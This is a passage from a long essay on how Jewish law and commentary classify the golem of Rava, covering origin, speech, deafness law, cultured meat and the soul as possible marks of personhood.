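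*Darkei Teshuvah* discusses whether a Jew may eat meat from an animal that a golem has slaughtered. Kosher slaughter is valid only if an eligible person performs it. If a knife falls by itself and cuts an animal's throat correctly, the meat is not kosher. The Mishnah accepts slaughter by a deaf-mute, a child or an insane person as long as someone competent is watching, so a golem's muteness and lack of understanding would not automatically disqualify it. According to Bleich, the conclusion is that if Ashkenazi considered the golem human, the meat is permissible when a golem slaughters under proper supervision.

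Bleich thinks the conclusion goes too far. Being human would not be enough to qualify a golem to slaughter, because meat is not kosher if a non-Jew slaughtered the animal. *Darkei Teshuvah* must therefore suppose that Ashkenazi regarded the golem as Jewish as well as human, which leaves unclear why it could not join a quorum. Tzadok ha-Kohen's answer, that the commandments do not bind a golem, could explain the exclusion, but Bleich says the same reason ought to disqualify the golem from slaughtering.

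The earlier inference from the exemption to the golem's humanity also has a problem, because Ashkenazi may have been arguing in the alternative. Lawyers do this when they say that a client was not there and that, even if he was, he did nothing wrong. Ashkenazi may have granted for the sake of argument that the man was human, to show that Rabbi Zeira would be innocent even so. In that case, the exemption would not show that Ashkenazi believed the man was human.

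Ashkenazi's actual view is uncertain, as the debate over the quorum showed. *Darkei Teshuvah* therefore has a fair argument that he seriously considered that the golem might be human, but only a weak one that he believed it was.

The inference is still useful because it separates whether a being is human from whether killing it is homicide, two questions that the rest of the debate tends to treat as one. Emden and Leiner argue from "he may be killed" to "he is an animal", or the reverse. If Ashkenazi's reading were sound, a being could be human and still fall outside the law of homicide, and so not be a person in the sense used here.

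### Exempt, permitted and harmless

"It was not murder" can mean at least three things: that no court would execute the killer, that the law of homicide does not forbid the act, or that nothing is wrong with the act at all. Under Maimonides' rule, discussed above, a court does not execute a Jew who kills a non-Jew, but the killing is still forbidden.

Ashkenazi moves between the first two meanings. In the Hebrew on Sefaria, he says that the killing involves no *issur*, or prohibition, of bloodshed, then explains that a killer is *hayav*, or liable, only for someone formed in a womb. The second statement is about punishment, and so is the verse, which says that the killer's blood shall be shed. Even if the verse excludes Rava's man, it shows only that his killer is not put to death. Ashkenazi needs a further argument to show that the killing was allowed, and he does not give one.

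The Talmud says of the Noahide commandments that the prohibition is itself the death sentence, so for non-Jews, a case that falls outside the penalty probably falls outside the prohibition as well. For Jews, an act can be exempt from the penalty and still be forbidden. The clearest example is killing a fetus, the same case that produced the reading. Bleich explains that many authorities hold that a Jew who kills a fetus has not committed homicide, but agree that the act is forbidden on other grounds.

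Navon adds that rabbinic sources place the arrival of the soul at conception or at forty days, but do not give the fetus the standing of a full person until it emerges from the womb. So Jewish law already recognises a being that most authorities think has some kind of soul, and killing it is not homicide for a Jew but is still a serious wrong. A golem could be in the same position, even though Rabbi Zeira was innocent of murder.

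Bleich makes this distinction when he discusses a human being grown entirely in an incubator. He would count such a person as human, except that the killer might escape punishment. A note in hebrewbible.app's *창세기 9:6의 Halakhah* is firmer, saying that Genesis 9:6 doesn't support the idea that anyone may kill a person born of in vitro fertilization with impunity.

Emden makes the boldest claim, that killing a golem is no transgression at all. This does not follow from his premise that a golem has the life of an animal, because Jewish law forbids cruelty to animals and that protection ought to cover the golem too. Rabbi Zeira's order to return to dust may have been painless, but Bleich treats it as an open question whether killing an animal painlessly and for no purpose counts as cruelty. Emden's position would have been easier to defend if he had claimed only that Rabbi Zeira had a good enough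 reason. He also does not address ownership. If the golem was like a calf, it presumably belonged to Rava, and destroying a colleague's animal without asking is normally an offence.

Bleich adds that if a golem isn't human only because it lacks a human soul, it could still be an animal. But if it isn't human because it has no human parents, then by the same reasoning it shouldn't count as an animal, since it has no animal parents either. In that case, the laws about cruelty might not apply to it, and it would be closer to an object.

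Even objects have some protection. Navon cites the verse in Exodus that forbids priests to climb to the altar by steps, in case they expose their nakedness. According to the midrash, the rule protects the dignity of the stones, and if people must not shame stones, which feel nothing, they must be all the more careful with one another. Navon concludes that how people treat a being can matter even if it is not a person, though in this case it is the people who benefit.

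Ashkenazi himself sets a more definite limit. He assumes that Rabbi Zeira should not have destroyed a man who had a use. He does not name a rule behind this, but the obvious candidate is *bal tashhit*, the ban on needless destruction, which the rabbis derived from a law in Deuteronomy against cutting down fruit trees during a siege. On his view, nobody may destroy a useful golem for no reason.

This protection is much weaker than a person's. Maimonides allows someone to cut down a fruit tree that is damaging other trees, or one whose wood is worth more than its fruit. If the same exceptions applied to a golem, its owner could destroy it whenever it became a nuisance or its clay was worth more than its work.

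## Whether the way a being was made decides its status

Tzvi Ashkenazi argued that killing a golem is not bloodshed because a golem does not form in a womb. His argument did not depend on whether the golem could think, speak or feel. He used an origin criterion, under which a being's status depends on how it came to exist. Under the alternative, a capacity criterion, status depends on what a being can do or undergo, such as speaking, reasoning or being conscious.

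The origin criterion comes in two versions. One requires a person to be born of a human being. The other places any being made by miracle outside the ordinary categories of the law, whatever it is like. Both exclude Rava's man, so writers on the golem have rarely needed to choose between them. But only the birth version excludes a being that was made without a miracle and had no human mother.

### Why a horse is a horse

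The birth version has some support from outside the golem literature. Bleich repeats a question attributed to the Talmudist Chaim Soloveitchik: is a horse a horse because it has the characteristics of one, or because its mother was a horse? The answer is that its mother was a horse. The Mishnah applies the same rule to food. The offspring of a kosher animal is kosher even if it looks like a non-kosher species, and the offspring of a non-kosher animal is not kosher even if it looks like a kosher one. Bleich likewise argues that the child of human beings is human even if it lacks reason.

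The origin criterion has the advantage of explaining why a newborn baby is a person, which is hard to explain if persons are beings who can reason.

But the horse rule shows only that birth is enough, and it could hardly show that birth is necessary, since the first horse had no mother. In Bleich's own account, the first human beings were human because of attributes they received at creation, and their descendants inherited the status. If a new kind of being had those attributes, the horse rule would not be a reason to deny it human status. That would require a text that makes birth a condition. Ashkenazi offered Genesis 9:6, but his reading of it is doubtful.

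### Things made by miracle

Joseph Rosen holds in his responsa *Tzafnat Paneah* that a golem has no existence in Jewish law. Navon takes his reason to be that a creature made through Sefer Yetzirah is made miraculously. Rosen's view does not depend on Genesis 9:6. It is harsher than Jacob Emden's view, which gave the golem the status of an animal.

Navon finds the idea behind Rosen's view in a discussion of Adam's diet at Sanhedrin 59b. The Talmud says that God did not allow Adam to eat meat, but a tradition holds that angels roasted meat for him in Eden. The Talmud reconciles the two by supposing that the angels' meat came from heaven. It then tells a story, reproduced in Sefaria's *Lab Grown Meat*, to show that such meat exists. Rabbi Shimon ben Halafta met some roaring lions and quoted a verse about lions seeking their food from God. Two pieces of meat came down. The lions ate one, and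 he took the other to the study hall to ask whether it was permitted. The scholars told him, as *Meat from the Heavens* translates it, "Nothing impure descends from heaven."

The scholars are still using the ordinary categories when they classify the meat as pure. The Talmud goes further in the next exchange, where a Rabbi Zeira, perhaps the one who met Rava's man, asks what the law would be if something shaped like a donkey came down. Rabbi Abbahu mocks the question and repeats that nothing impure descends from heaven. Donkeys are not kosher, so he seems to think that a thing's origin outweighs its appearance.

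The Jewish Press' *The Fat of the Land* (2018) compares the heavenly meat with the calf that Hanina and Oshaya made. The comparison is natural, although God sent the meat and the two sages made the calf themselves. Both are less similar to the golem than to each other. Navon writes that the idea of miraculous beings having no moral status is "found" at Sanhedrin 59b, but the passage is about what people may eat, and nobody in it asks how to treat a living creature that came from heaven.

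A tradition about the prophet Elisha and the widow whose jar of oil kept pouring (2 Kings 4) seems to be better evidence, but it has two explanations. As *Cultivated Meat and Kosher Considerations* quotes it, the widow owes no tithe on the oil because it came from a miracle. The same article cites a different explanation from *Kli Chemdah*, a commentary on the Torah, which says that the oil in the jar had already been tithed and that a miraculous increase takes on the status of the substance it grew from. If that is right, the new oil was exempt because it inherited its status, much as a foal does, and not because the miracle put it outside the law. This rule would presumably give Rava's man the status of dust, but it would give Adam the same status.

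The other authority usually cited here is the Hazon Ish, who thought that a being made through Sefer Yetzirah likely has none of the rights of a human, let alone a Jew. His readers disagree about the reason. Navon lists him with those who deny status to miraculous beings, while Grossman places him next to Moses Cordovero, whose objection was that such a being had no human soul. The wording fits both readings, because "made through Sefer Yetzirah" could be the ground for excluding the being or could simply identify which beings he meant. Since he said only "likely," he also supports the origin criterion less firmly than Rosen does.

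### A calf that was never born

Most rulings that apply the principle concern animals, where a mistake costs much less than it would with a man.

Isaiah Horowitz, an early seventeenth-century kabbalist known as the Shelah after the initials of his book, defended Joseph's brothers by appealing to how a being was made. Genesis says that Joseph brought their father a bad report of them. According to the rabbis, he accused them of eating limbs taken from living animals and of sexual misconduct. Horowitz suggests that Joseph misunderstood what he saw. The brothers had made the animals using divine names, and an animal made that way needs no ritual slaughter and may be eaten alive, because it was not produced by reproduction. As for the charge of sexual misconduct, some combinations of names produce males and others females, so perhaps the brothers had made a woman and, in Grossman's translation,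 "strolled" with her.

Horowitz is certain about the animals but says only "perhaps" about the woman. If "strolled" is a euphemism for sex, his defence requires her to be neither a woman nor an animal, which is close to what Rosen later said of the golem. Calling her an animal in human shape, as Emden called the golem, would not help the brothers, because the laws given to Noah also forbid sex with animals.

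The defence also leaves out the animals' pain. A rule about slaughter may not cover a created calf, but if the calf can feel, being eaten alive will hurt it as much as it would hurt any other calf.

Meir Leibush Wisser, the nineteenth-century commentator known as Malbim, had a similar problem with Abraham, who serves his three visitors curds, milk and a calf in Genesis 18. Jewish law forbids eating meat with milk, and a rabbinic tradition holds that Abraham kept the whole Torah before God gave it. The verse refers to the calf "that he had made", which would ordinarily mean "prepared". Malbim takes it to mean that Abraham had created the calf through Sefer Yetzirah, and that its meat could therefore be eaten with milk. Grossman reports that Shlomo ha-Cohen of Vilna also exempted created animals from the ban. The Torah forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk, and a created calf has no mother,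 so the exemption has at least some basis in the text.

Chaim Elazar Shapira of Munkács held that a created animal may still need slaughtering despite these exemptions, for the sake of onlookers rather than the animal, since someone who sees people eating what looks like an ordinary calf may think they are sinning. Malbim held that this concern did not arise in Abraham's case because everyone knew he made animals.

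Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin decided that a created animal could not be a sacrifice. Leviticus 22:27 introduces its rule with the words "When a bull or a sheep or a goat is born", and he read being born as a condition. The same verse requires a newborn animal to wait until its eighth day before anyone offers it. Bleich reports that Chaim Palaggi, a nineteenth-century rabbi of Izmir, discussed whether a created animal must wait as well, a question that matters only if such an animal can be offered at all.

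Horowitz thinks a created animal is not legally an animal, so none of the laws about animals apply to it. Tzadok's argument looks similar, but he finds only that the animal fails to meet a condition in one law. The Talmud reads the same words, "when it is born", as excluding an animal delivered by caesarean section. A calf delivered that way cannot go on the altar, but it is still legally a calf, so it needs slaughtering and its meat may not be eaten with milk. If a created bull were not legally a bull, Tzadok would not have needed a verse to disqualify it.

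Ashkenazi and Rosen differ in the same way. Ashkenazi finds a condition about birth in the law of homicide, but even if he is right, that would not determine the golem's status under other laws. Rosen's view applies to every law. Citing the animal cases in support of either man therefore requires care, particularly because Horowitz and Malbim were trying to clear the Torah's heroes of apparent sins and had good reason to welcome an exemption.

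### Natural creation and laboratory meat

Two of Menahem Meiri's remarks suggest a reply to the miracle version. As the discussion of sorcery showed, he thought people could in principle produce creatures by natural means without sexual reproduction. Navon adds that Meiri, commenting on Sanhedrin 59b, says the principle about miraculous things does not extend to things made naturally. Together, these remarks imply that a creature without parents can have the ordinary status of its kind.

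Navon also cites Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, who regarded Sefer Yetzirah as natural science. If so, even Rava's man was not made by a miracle, and Rosen's reason for excluding him no longer holds. But ibn Shaprut is an odd source to cite for this, since he thought Rava's man was an illusion.

Asher Weiss denies that natural creation of this kind is possible. He relies on the midrash about the gnat and on Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, who explains why Pharaoh's magicians could imitate the first two plagues but not the third. They could turn water into blood and bring frogs up from the river because neither required making anything new, but turning dust into gnats was an act of creation, which only God can perform. Grossman points out that Charles Chavel, an expert on Nahmanides, takes the passage to mean that the magicians failed because God stopped them on that occasion.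 Even if Weiss reads Nahmanides correctly, Meiri was a rationalist and had no obligation to agree with Nahmanides.

Weiss's doubt, however, is about what people can make. He rejects the idea that the way a thing was made determines its status. In a 2022 essay on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising or slaughtering an animal, he says one must ask what the thing is, "its method of creation being entirely irrelevant" (Navon's translation).

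This is the clearest statement against the origin criterion, but it may be narrower than it sounds. Ynetnews quotes Weiss as saying at a conference, in answer to the question of whether cultured meat is meat, that it develops from stem cells and is not "created out of nothing", which only God can do. So he may consider the laboratory process irrelevant but still think the source of the cells matters, a position that Soloveitchik's remark about the horse would support.

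Other rabbis disagree about how far the source matters. According to VegNews' *Prominent Rabbi Deems Lab-Grown Pork Kosher* (2018), Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli authority on ethics and Jewish law, held that a pig's cell loses its original identity when it is used to produce food in this way. If he is right, a process can change what a thing is. Michael Abraham, answering a reader in *What do you think about meat grown in a lab?*, took no position on meat grown from cells, but he thought it clear that the ban on mixing meat and milk would not apply to meat synthesized entirely from molecules.

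Synthesized meat would be a good test of Weiss's principle, because it could match beef in every respect without deriving from a cow. If the method is entirely irrelevant, the meat is beef. But Abraham's answer implies that descent from an animal matters even when no miracle is involved.

### Would the strict authorities exclude a golem that could reason?

Bleich suggests the dispute may be smaller than it looks. The authorities who deny that a golem is human never mention one that can reason. In a footnote, he says it is "possible, but not demonstrable" that they would accept a reasoning golem as human.

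Navon relies on this suggestion to argue, without Bleich's caution, that even Ashkenazi and Rosen would grant personhood to a being with a human soul. The suggestion is quite plausible for Emden, whose case rested on the golem's lack of understanding.

It is much less plausible for the two men Navon has in mind. As Ashkenazi reads his verse, the victim must have formed inside a human being, and intelligence would not help a golem meet that requirement. Rosen objected to how the creature came into being, which its intelligence would not change. Either man might have reconsidered if he had met a golem that could argue with him, but he would have had to give up his stated reason. That he never discussed such a golem is poor evidence that he would have done so.

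### Neither birth nor miracle

The two versions of the origin criterion give different results for an engineered being, such as an intelligent machine. The birth version excludes it because it has no human mother. But that conclusion depends on Ashkenazi's reading of the verse, because the horse rule does not require birth.

The miracle version of the argument does not apply to machines, because engineers work by natural means. Meiri's comment would put their products outside the exemption even if he is wrong about how much natural means can achieve. To extend Rosen's view to machines, someone would have to argue that his real concern was the lack of parents and that the miracle was incidental. Horowitz mentions both the divine names and the absence of reproduction, but does not say whether the second would be enough without the first. Abraham's remark about synthesized meat suggests that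 the absence of reproduction might be enough, at least for the dietary laws.

Falling outside the exemption would not make the machine a person. A dishwasher is also made by natural means, and nobody thinks it has rights. The law would only classify the machine in the usual way. If it has no lineage to inherit a status from, its classification has to rest on its own characteristics, as the status of the first human beings did in Bleich's account. The characteristic most authorities looked for in Rava's man was speech.

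## Speech and intelligence as the mark of a person

In Genesis 2:7, God forms the first man from dust and breathes life into his nostrils, and the man becomes a *nefesh hayya*, a "living being". Genesis 1 has already used this phrase for fish, cattle and wild beasts, so if the breath only brought Adam to life, it did not set him apart from other animals.

Onkelos, to whom tradition credits the standard Aramaic translation of the Torah, avoided the problem by changing the phrase. In his version, the breath became "a speaking spirit" in man. Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation* explains that he took *nefesh* in its later sense of "spirit" and put "speaking" where the Hebrew has "living". Rashi kept the phrase but ranked the creatures it covers. In the translation on WideTorah's *Genesis 2:7*, he says that animals are living souls too, but man's soul is the most highly developed "because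 to him was granted understanding and speech". (His Hebrew is *de'ah ve-dibbur*, which Nevins translates as "intelligence and speech".)

Rava's man seems like an unfinished Adam. He was alive and could walk to Rabbi Zeira's house, but he did not speak. Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator of the early seventeenth century, concluded that Rava could not create "the power of the neshamah, which is the speech" (Grossman's translation). A Yom Kippur hymn ascribes knowledge and speech to God, and Eleazar of Worms, a thirteenth-century German mystic, took the line to mean that no human maker can confer them. Moshe Idel, whom Nevins cites, thinks it unlikely that the poet meant this.

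Rashi names intelligence and speech together, so readers naturally took the man's silence as a sign that he lacked intelligence, not just the physical ability to speak. But Rashi does not say that the two always go together. In *Sforno on Genesis 2:7*, the sixteenth-century Italian commentator Sforno wrote that even after receiving the breath of life, Adam was only a living creature, unable to speak, until God made him in the divine image.

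### Emden's argument

Jacob Emden based a legal argument on the man's silence. In responsum 2:82 of his *She'elat Ya'avetz*, he says he cannot see why his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, was ever unsure whether such a man could count toward a quorum of ten. Deaf-mutes, the mentally incompetent and children do not count, although they have at least a weak understanding and the child's will become full. Emden reasons that if even they are excluded, a man with no understanding at all surely is too.

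To exclude the man from the quorum, Emden needs to show only that the man ranks no higher than a deaf-mute. Emden seems to see this, because he adds that the man at any rate belongs in the class of deaf-mutes, since he did not reply when Rabbi Zeira spoke to him.

He then raises an objection to his own argument. Rava sent the man to Rabbi Zeira and the man went, so he apparently heard the instruction. But the law treats someone who hears and does not speak as fully competent, not as a deaf-mute, so the comparison fails.

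Emden replies that if the man had been able to hear, he would certainly have been fit to speak. Since he did not speak, Emden concludes that he could not hear and managed the errand by following signs and winks, as a trained dog would.

Both halves of Emden's reply are open to doubt. The law he has just cited has a category for people who hear but do not speak, so hearing does not guarantee speech. Barmash (2011), in *The Status of the Ḥeresh and of Sign Language*, notes that deaf people who do not speak almost always have working voices. They do not speak because people learn to do so by hearing others. This is a reason to expect a deaf person to be silent, but Emden needs a reason to conclude that a silent person is deaf. He may have assumed that an ordinary mute person has suffered some injury and that Rava would not have made a man with a damaged tongue, but he does not say so.

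The comparison with a dog has a different problem, which is that deaf people also understood gestures. The Mishnah allows a deaf-mute man to marry and divorce by gesture (Yevamot 14:1). A creature that finds its way to another scholar's house after a few signs could resemble either a trained dog or a deaf man. Emden supports his choice by citing *Hesed le-Avraham* on the golem's animal vitality. Without that book, his argument gives the golem the status of a deaf-mute, not a lower one. This would still exclude the golem from the quorum, but it would not permit killing him, because killing a deaf-mute is murder.

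The Hida made the more modest argument in *Birkei Yosef*, his work on the main code. Grossman reports him as saying that even if Rava's man was human, he could not speak and so had the status of a deaf-mute, and deaf-mutes do not count. This argument makes no claim about animals, but the same objection about the errand applies. It would also exclude only golems that are deaf as well as mute.

### The deaf-mute in classical law

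Both arguments depend on the rule about the *heresh*. (The English term "deaf-mute" suits the historical sources, as Barmash notes, but can offend people today.) According to the Talmud (Hagigah 2b), a person who can speak but not hear, or hear but not speak, is of sound mind. Only a person who can do neither belongs with the mentally incompetent and the child.

On the pilgrimage festivals, for example, Jews had to appear at the Temple in Jerusalem and rejoice there by sharing a sacrificial meal. A person who lacked only hearing or only speech did not have to appear, but still had to rejoice. The heresh was exempt from both, because he was exempt from all the commandments. Barmash points out that the rabbis treated no other physical disability this way. A blind man could not read the Torah aloud for the congregation, because the reader must see the text, but he could take part in activities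 that do not require sight.

The rabbis were less certain about the mind of the heresh than this rule suggests. Rabbi Eleazar would not let produce that a heresh had set aside for the priests go back to ordinary use, which makes sense only if the heresh might have been competent to set it aside. At Yevamot 113, Rav Ashi asks whether Rabbi Eleazar was unsure whether such a person's mind was clear at all, or thought it was clear at some times and not at others. The answer would affect divorce, because if a heresh's mind never changes, he can end a marriage as validly as he entered it, but if its clarity varies, he might have been lucid at the wedding and not at the divorce.

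The Talmud leaves the question undecided. Emden took his phrase for the deaf-mute's "weak understanding" from this discussion, so his comparison rests partly on a point the rabbis did not settle.

A story in the Talmud (Hagigah 3a) gives reason for caution about treating speech as a test of intelligence. As a column in the Jewish Press (2022) retells it, two mute relatives of Rabbi Yohanan ben Gudgada attended the lectures of Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, the editor of the Mishnah, and understood them completely. In the Talmud, nobody discovers how much they have learned until Rabbi Judah prays for them and they begin to speak.

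Some laws exclude people who cannot speak for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so these exclusions are not evidence about what such people are. One such law concerns *halitzah*, the ceremony that frees a childless widow from having to marry her husband's brother. The Torah gives both of them words to say. In the passage translated in Hebrew Bible Study's *Jerusalem Talmud Chagigah*, Rabbi Yohanan disqualifies deaf-mutes because they cannot say them. Maimonides rejects a witness who has lost the ability to speak, even if his mind is sound and he can write, because witnesses must testify aloud.

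### How the rule changed

A seventeenth-century case already showed the trouble with the rule. Menachem Mendel Krochmal, quoted in Sefaria's *The Status of the Deaf in Jewish Law*, remembered a tailor in Cracow who neither heard nor spoke. The tailor was very clever, sold the clothes he made, and often appeared in the rabbinical court as plaintiff or defendant. Many people in the community understood his gestures. Krochmal nevertheless held that the law makes no distinctions among deaf-mutes. When the tailor married, a brother stood beside him under the canopy to explain the ceremony in signs.

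In the Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Minimal Prayer-Life*, Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin explains the rule by saying that people born deaf lack understanding because they cannot learn it from others. On that reasoning, a way of teaching deaf people should remove the lack, and the rule might then lapse. He also used this explanation against Emden, since a being made full-grown might have an adult's mind without learning anything.

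By the middle of the nineteenth century, several Jewish communities had schools that tried to educate deaf pupils. Teachers in Vienna invited the Hungarian rabbi Abraham Samuel Benjamin Sofer to visit theirs, and according to his son, what he saw astonished him so much that he began to doubt whether deaf people were exempt from the commandments. Barmash cautions that many of the pupils in these early schools had apparently lost their hearing only after they learned to speak.

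Alexander Samuel Heilprin, a Galician rabbi of the next generation, went further in the case of an educated deaf man who could read lips and do business. Heilprin argued that the old rule covered only someone who learned nothing beyond what he could work out from gestures, and that everyone would agree this man's mind was sound. But his ruling, in a case of halitzah, applied only to that man. Isaac Herzog, later chief rabbi of Israel, called another deaf man's intelligent writing the best possible proof of intelligence and compared modern education to a complete cure. But he would not issue a general ruling, because he felt bound to be strict where any doubt remained.

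Other authorities kept the presumption. Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century American authority, held that deafness indicates some defect of intelligence, though he thought the ability to speak mostly makes up for it. The authorities listed in Sefaria's *The Minyan / Who Can Be Counted in a Minyan?* disagree about whether a wise deaf-mute is bound by the commandments. Some recent ones count him toward the quorum of ten because that requirement is only rabbinic, but they suggest omitting the leader's repetition of the main prayer in case he does not count.

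In most of these cases, deaf people had to prove their intelligence by doing what hearing people do. Educators often thought the same way. Lau's *Marriage in Sign Language* quotes the founder of a school for the deaf in Haifa, who wrote in 1966 that nobody still disputed that speech training was the only effective method. But in 1960 the linguist William Stokoe had already published an analysis of sign language as an ordered system with its own syntax. In 1979, Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi showed that sign languages are as complex and abstract as spoken ones, so a person could have a complete language without speech.

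The law committee of the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox movement that regards halakha as binding but open to development, unanimously approved Barmash's responsum in 2011. The responsum, as quoted in JDCC's *A Clearly Articulated Message*, holds that deaf people who sign and do not speak are "no longer to be considered mentally incapacitated". They are bound by the commandments, can marry in sign language, and can lead prayers in it where the congregation signs.

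This change can be understood in two ways. On Herzog's account, education changed deaf people, so the old rule may have been right for its time. Abraham, in *A Wise Deaf Person*, also cites the new teaching methods as his reason for thinking the law has changed. Barmash says in a footnote that hearing people's understanding changed, which would mean that the rule was often wrong from the start. Both are probably partly right, since a deaf child who is taught no language does suffer for it. But the tailor of Cracow had no modern school, and his neighbours could see that he was clever.

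The rule is even harder to defend for people who become deaf as adults. Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto, considered the case of a man whom Germans had caught looking for vegetables for his starving fellow workers. According to Cohen's summary in *Teshuvos Mi'maamakim #40* (2018), the Germans beat him until he lost his hearing and speech, but his mind was unharmed, and he asked whether he could still be counted in a quorum. Grossman notes that authorities disagree about whether the classical rule covers such people, and that Yehoshua Neuwirth, a twentieth-century authority on Sabbath law, found it very puzzling to apply the rule to them.

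### Competence is not personhood

No one had ever doubted that deaf people were persons, so none of these rabbis asked whether they had become persons. Emden assumes this when he says that whoever kills a deaf-mute is liable. He also mentions the deaf-mute's weak understanding, but he puts membership in the people of Israel first, and that comes from birth. By Chaim Soloveitchik's rule about the horse, the child of human parents is human whether or not it can reason.

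So the law of the heresh followed the evidence about what deaf people could do, but only in deciding their duties and powers. It offers no example of a being that became a person by showing intelligence. If a golem wrote letters as good as those of Herzog's correspondent, Emden could no longer maintain that it had no understanding, but he could still say that, unlike the deaf man, it had no human parents.

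The history gives a reason to distrust the inference that a being that does not speak cannot reason. For centuries, learned people presumed this of those who neither heard nor spoke, even when they met someone like the tailor. They had far more experience of deaf people than anyone had of golems. Their mistake excluded deaf people from the quorum and denied them much of their legal independence, but deaf people's birth still protected their lives. A golem has no such protection, so the same mistake could lead to its being killed.

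### Parrots, infants and people in a coma

A parrot is a counterexample to the idea that speech makes a person, since it can pronounce words but is an animal. Rashi would presumably answer that it has speech without intelligence.

Balaam's donkey in Numbers 22 is a better test. When Balaam beats her, she asks what she has done to deserve it and reminds him how long he has ridden her. Hidabroot's *Parashat Balak* suggests that God may have temporarily raised her perception as well as giving her speech, so she would briefly have had both things Rashi mentions. Balaam tells her he would kill her if he had a sword. An angel rebukes him for the beating, but nothing in the story suggests that killing her would have been murder. A defender of the speech criterion could reply that God put the words in her mouth, so they were not hers. But that reply makes personhood depend on whose thoughts the words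 express, so the ability to produce speech would prove little by itself.

A man who loses his voice does not lose his status as a person, because gestures can replace speech as the usual evidence of a sound mind. When such a man seems to want a divorce, the Mishnah has people test him three times to see whether he nods for yes and shakes his head for no at the right moments (Gittin 7:1). If he does, they write the divorce document for his wife.

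Killing a newborn is murder, although a newborn cannot reason. This is a problem for the view that intelligence makes a person and speech only reveals it. Emden's remark that a child will grow into understanding suggests that the potential for intelligence might be enough. That would cover most infants, but not an infant who is certain to die within a week or an adult whose mind will never recover. Emden says that killing the mentally incompetent is also punishable, and he does not make this depend on a cure.

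Temporary loss of understanding does not remove this protection either. A man as drunk as the biblical Lot, who did not know what he was doing, counts as mentally incompetent and is exempt from every commandment until he sobers up, but it is still forbidden to kill him.

In *Can a Golem be counted as part of a minyan?*, Samuel asks whether a human being in a deep coma would also count as a golem, since he shows no visible signs of personhood. He directs the question at Ashkenazi, who can easily answer that the man formed in his mother's womb like everyone else. The question is a much better objection to anyone who makes intelligence the test. Samuel himself proposes that a being capable of thought and self-reflection is a person whatever its origin. If he means that only such beings are persons, his proposal excludes the man in the coma.

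Jewish law does not treat a person in a coma as a golem. Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century authority on medical questions, held that the duty to preserve the lives of the dying rests on the sanctity of life, not its quality, according to Olam Hahalachah. His main proof was the rule that people must break the Sabbath to save a life, even one that can last only a short time. He also relied on Emden, who had ruled that people do not own their bodies and so may not harm themselves. Emden evidently did not think that a human life loses its protection when its mental powers fail, though he denied that protection to the man Rava created because he had no mental powers.

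Nevins tries to link personhood to mental abilities without excluding people who lack them. He warns that any precise definition will leave out some human beings, and suggests that those who cannot form responsible relationships still belong to the class of people who can. This view covers infants and people in a coma, and is probably close to what most people believe. But they belong to that class because they are human, which in practice means because their parents are human.

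Rava's man had no parents, so his abilities were the only evidence of what kind of being he was. That may be why his silence mattered so much more than a deaf man's.

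## The soul as the mark of a person

Several authorities said that Rava's man was silent because he had no soul, or only the kind that animals have. On this view, a human soul makes a being a person, and speech and intelligence are signs of that soul. Most who held this view were kabbalists or commentators on the Talmud's stories. They wanted to know how far human power extends, and few were ruling on whether anyone may kill a golem.

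### Three words for the soul

Hebrew has three common words for the soul or spirit. *Neshamah* also means breath, *ruah* also means wind, and *nefesh* can mean a living creature or a life. The Bible does not consistently distinguish between them. God breathes a *neshamah* of life into Adam, but in Genesis 7:22 the animals that drown in the flood also have a *neshamah* in their nostrils.

Kabbalists later ranked the nefesh, which keeps the body alive, as the lowest of the three, the ruah as the middle, and the neshamah as the highest and closest to God. A commentary in *Soul Steps* describes the ruah as the part of a person that rules the animal instincts of the nefesh. Philosophers used the words differently. Navon quotes Maimonides as holding that "nefesh" has several meanings, including the vitality of any sentient being, human reason, the will, and whatever remains of a person after death.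 Someone who says that a golem has no nefesh could be denying any of these.

Jewish thinkers also disagreed about how many souls a person has. *Nishmat Chayyim*, a seventeenth-century treatise by Menasseh ben Israel, holds that a human being has a single soul with three powers: growth, appetite and intellect. It borrows a comparison from Maimonides, in which three dark places are all lit, but one by a lamp, one by the moon and one by the sun. In the same way, a man and a donkey both grow and feel, but the man does so through a human soul and the donkey through a donkey's, so their powers of growth and feeling share only a name.

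The Tanya, the founding work of Chabad Hasidism, teaches what Sefaria's *Sources* calls the "Doctrine of Two Souls". Sefaria's *Sha'arei Avodah* identifies them as a divine soul and an animal soul, and finds a hint of both in Genesis 2:7, where the Hebrew word for "formed" is spelled with two *yod*s.

If people have both an animal soul and a higher one, a golem could be a human being with only the animal soul. If the human soul is single, a golem cannot have the animal part alone. Rava's man must then have walked either because he had a complete human soul or because of something quite unlike what makes other men walk.

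### Cordovero's "mere life"

Cordovero makes the most emphatic argument that a golem has no soul in *Pardes rimonim (Garden of Pomegranates)*, written in Safed by 1549. In Grossman's translation, he calls it preposterous that people could have the power to bring a neshamah, nefesh and ruah down into such a body, even if the maker works with the letters of the alphabet.

Cordovero seems to reason that a soul comes from above, so making a body does not produce one, and no human technique can make a soul descend. But the man Rava made walked, so something animated him. Cordovero calls this "mere life" and compares it to the life of an animal.

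He generally accepted that divine names have power, and elsewhere in the book he praises Eleazar of Worms, Nahmanides and others who knew the power of the Name but did not trouble their Creator by using it. A reader of Sefer Yetzirah might expect the letters to be enough to make a soul. In the passage translated in Sefaria's *The Golem*, God combines the twenty-two letters and forms with them "the soul of all" that he has created or will create. If people can learn to combine letters too, it is not obvious why they could not also make souls.

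Cordovero expresses disbelief at this possibility more than he argues against it. Bleich found a different answer in *Hesed le-Avraham*, the book Emden cited for the golem's animal vitality. Navon reports that Bleich takes the book to mean that Sefer Yetzirah is too weak a tool to give a golem a soul, which might leave open the possibility that a better tool could succeed.

Cordovero's "mere life" also has to account for abilities that another text attributes to the soul. That text, on the same Sefaria sheet as the Tanya material, describes the body as a garment cut to fit the soul, which uses the limbs as a woodcutter uses an axe. As proof, it says that eyes see and ears hear only while the soul is in them. By that standard, the man who found his way to Rabbi Zeira's house had a soul. Cordovero can reply that mere life is enough to move a body, but then movement is no longer evidence that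 anyone has a soul.

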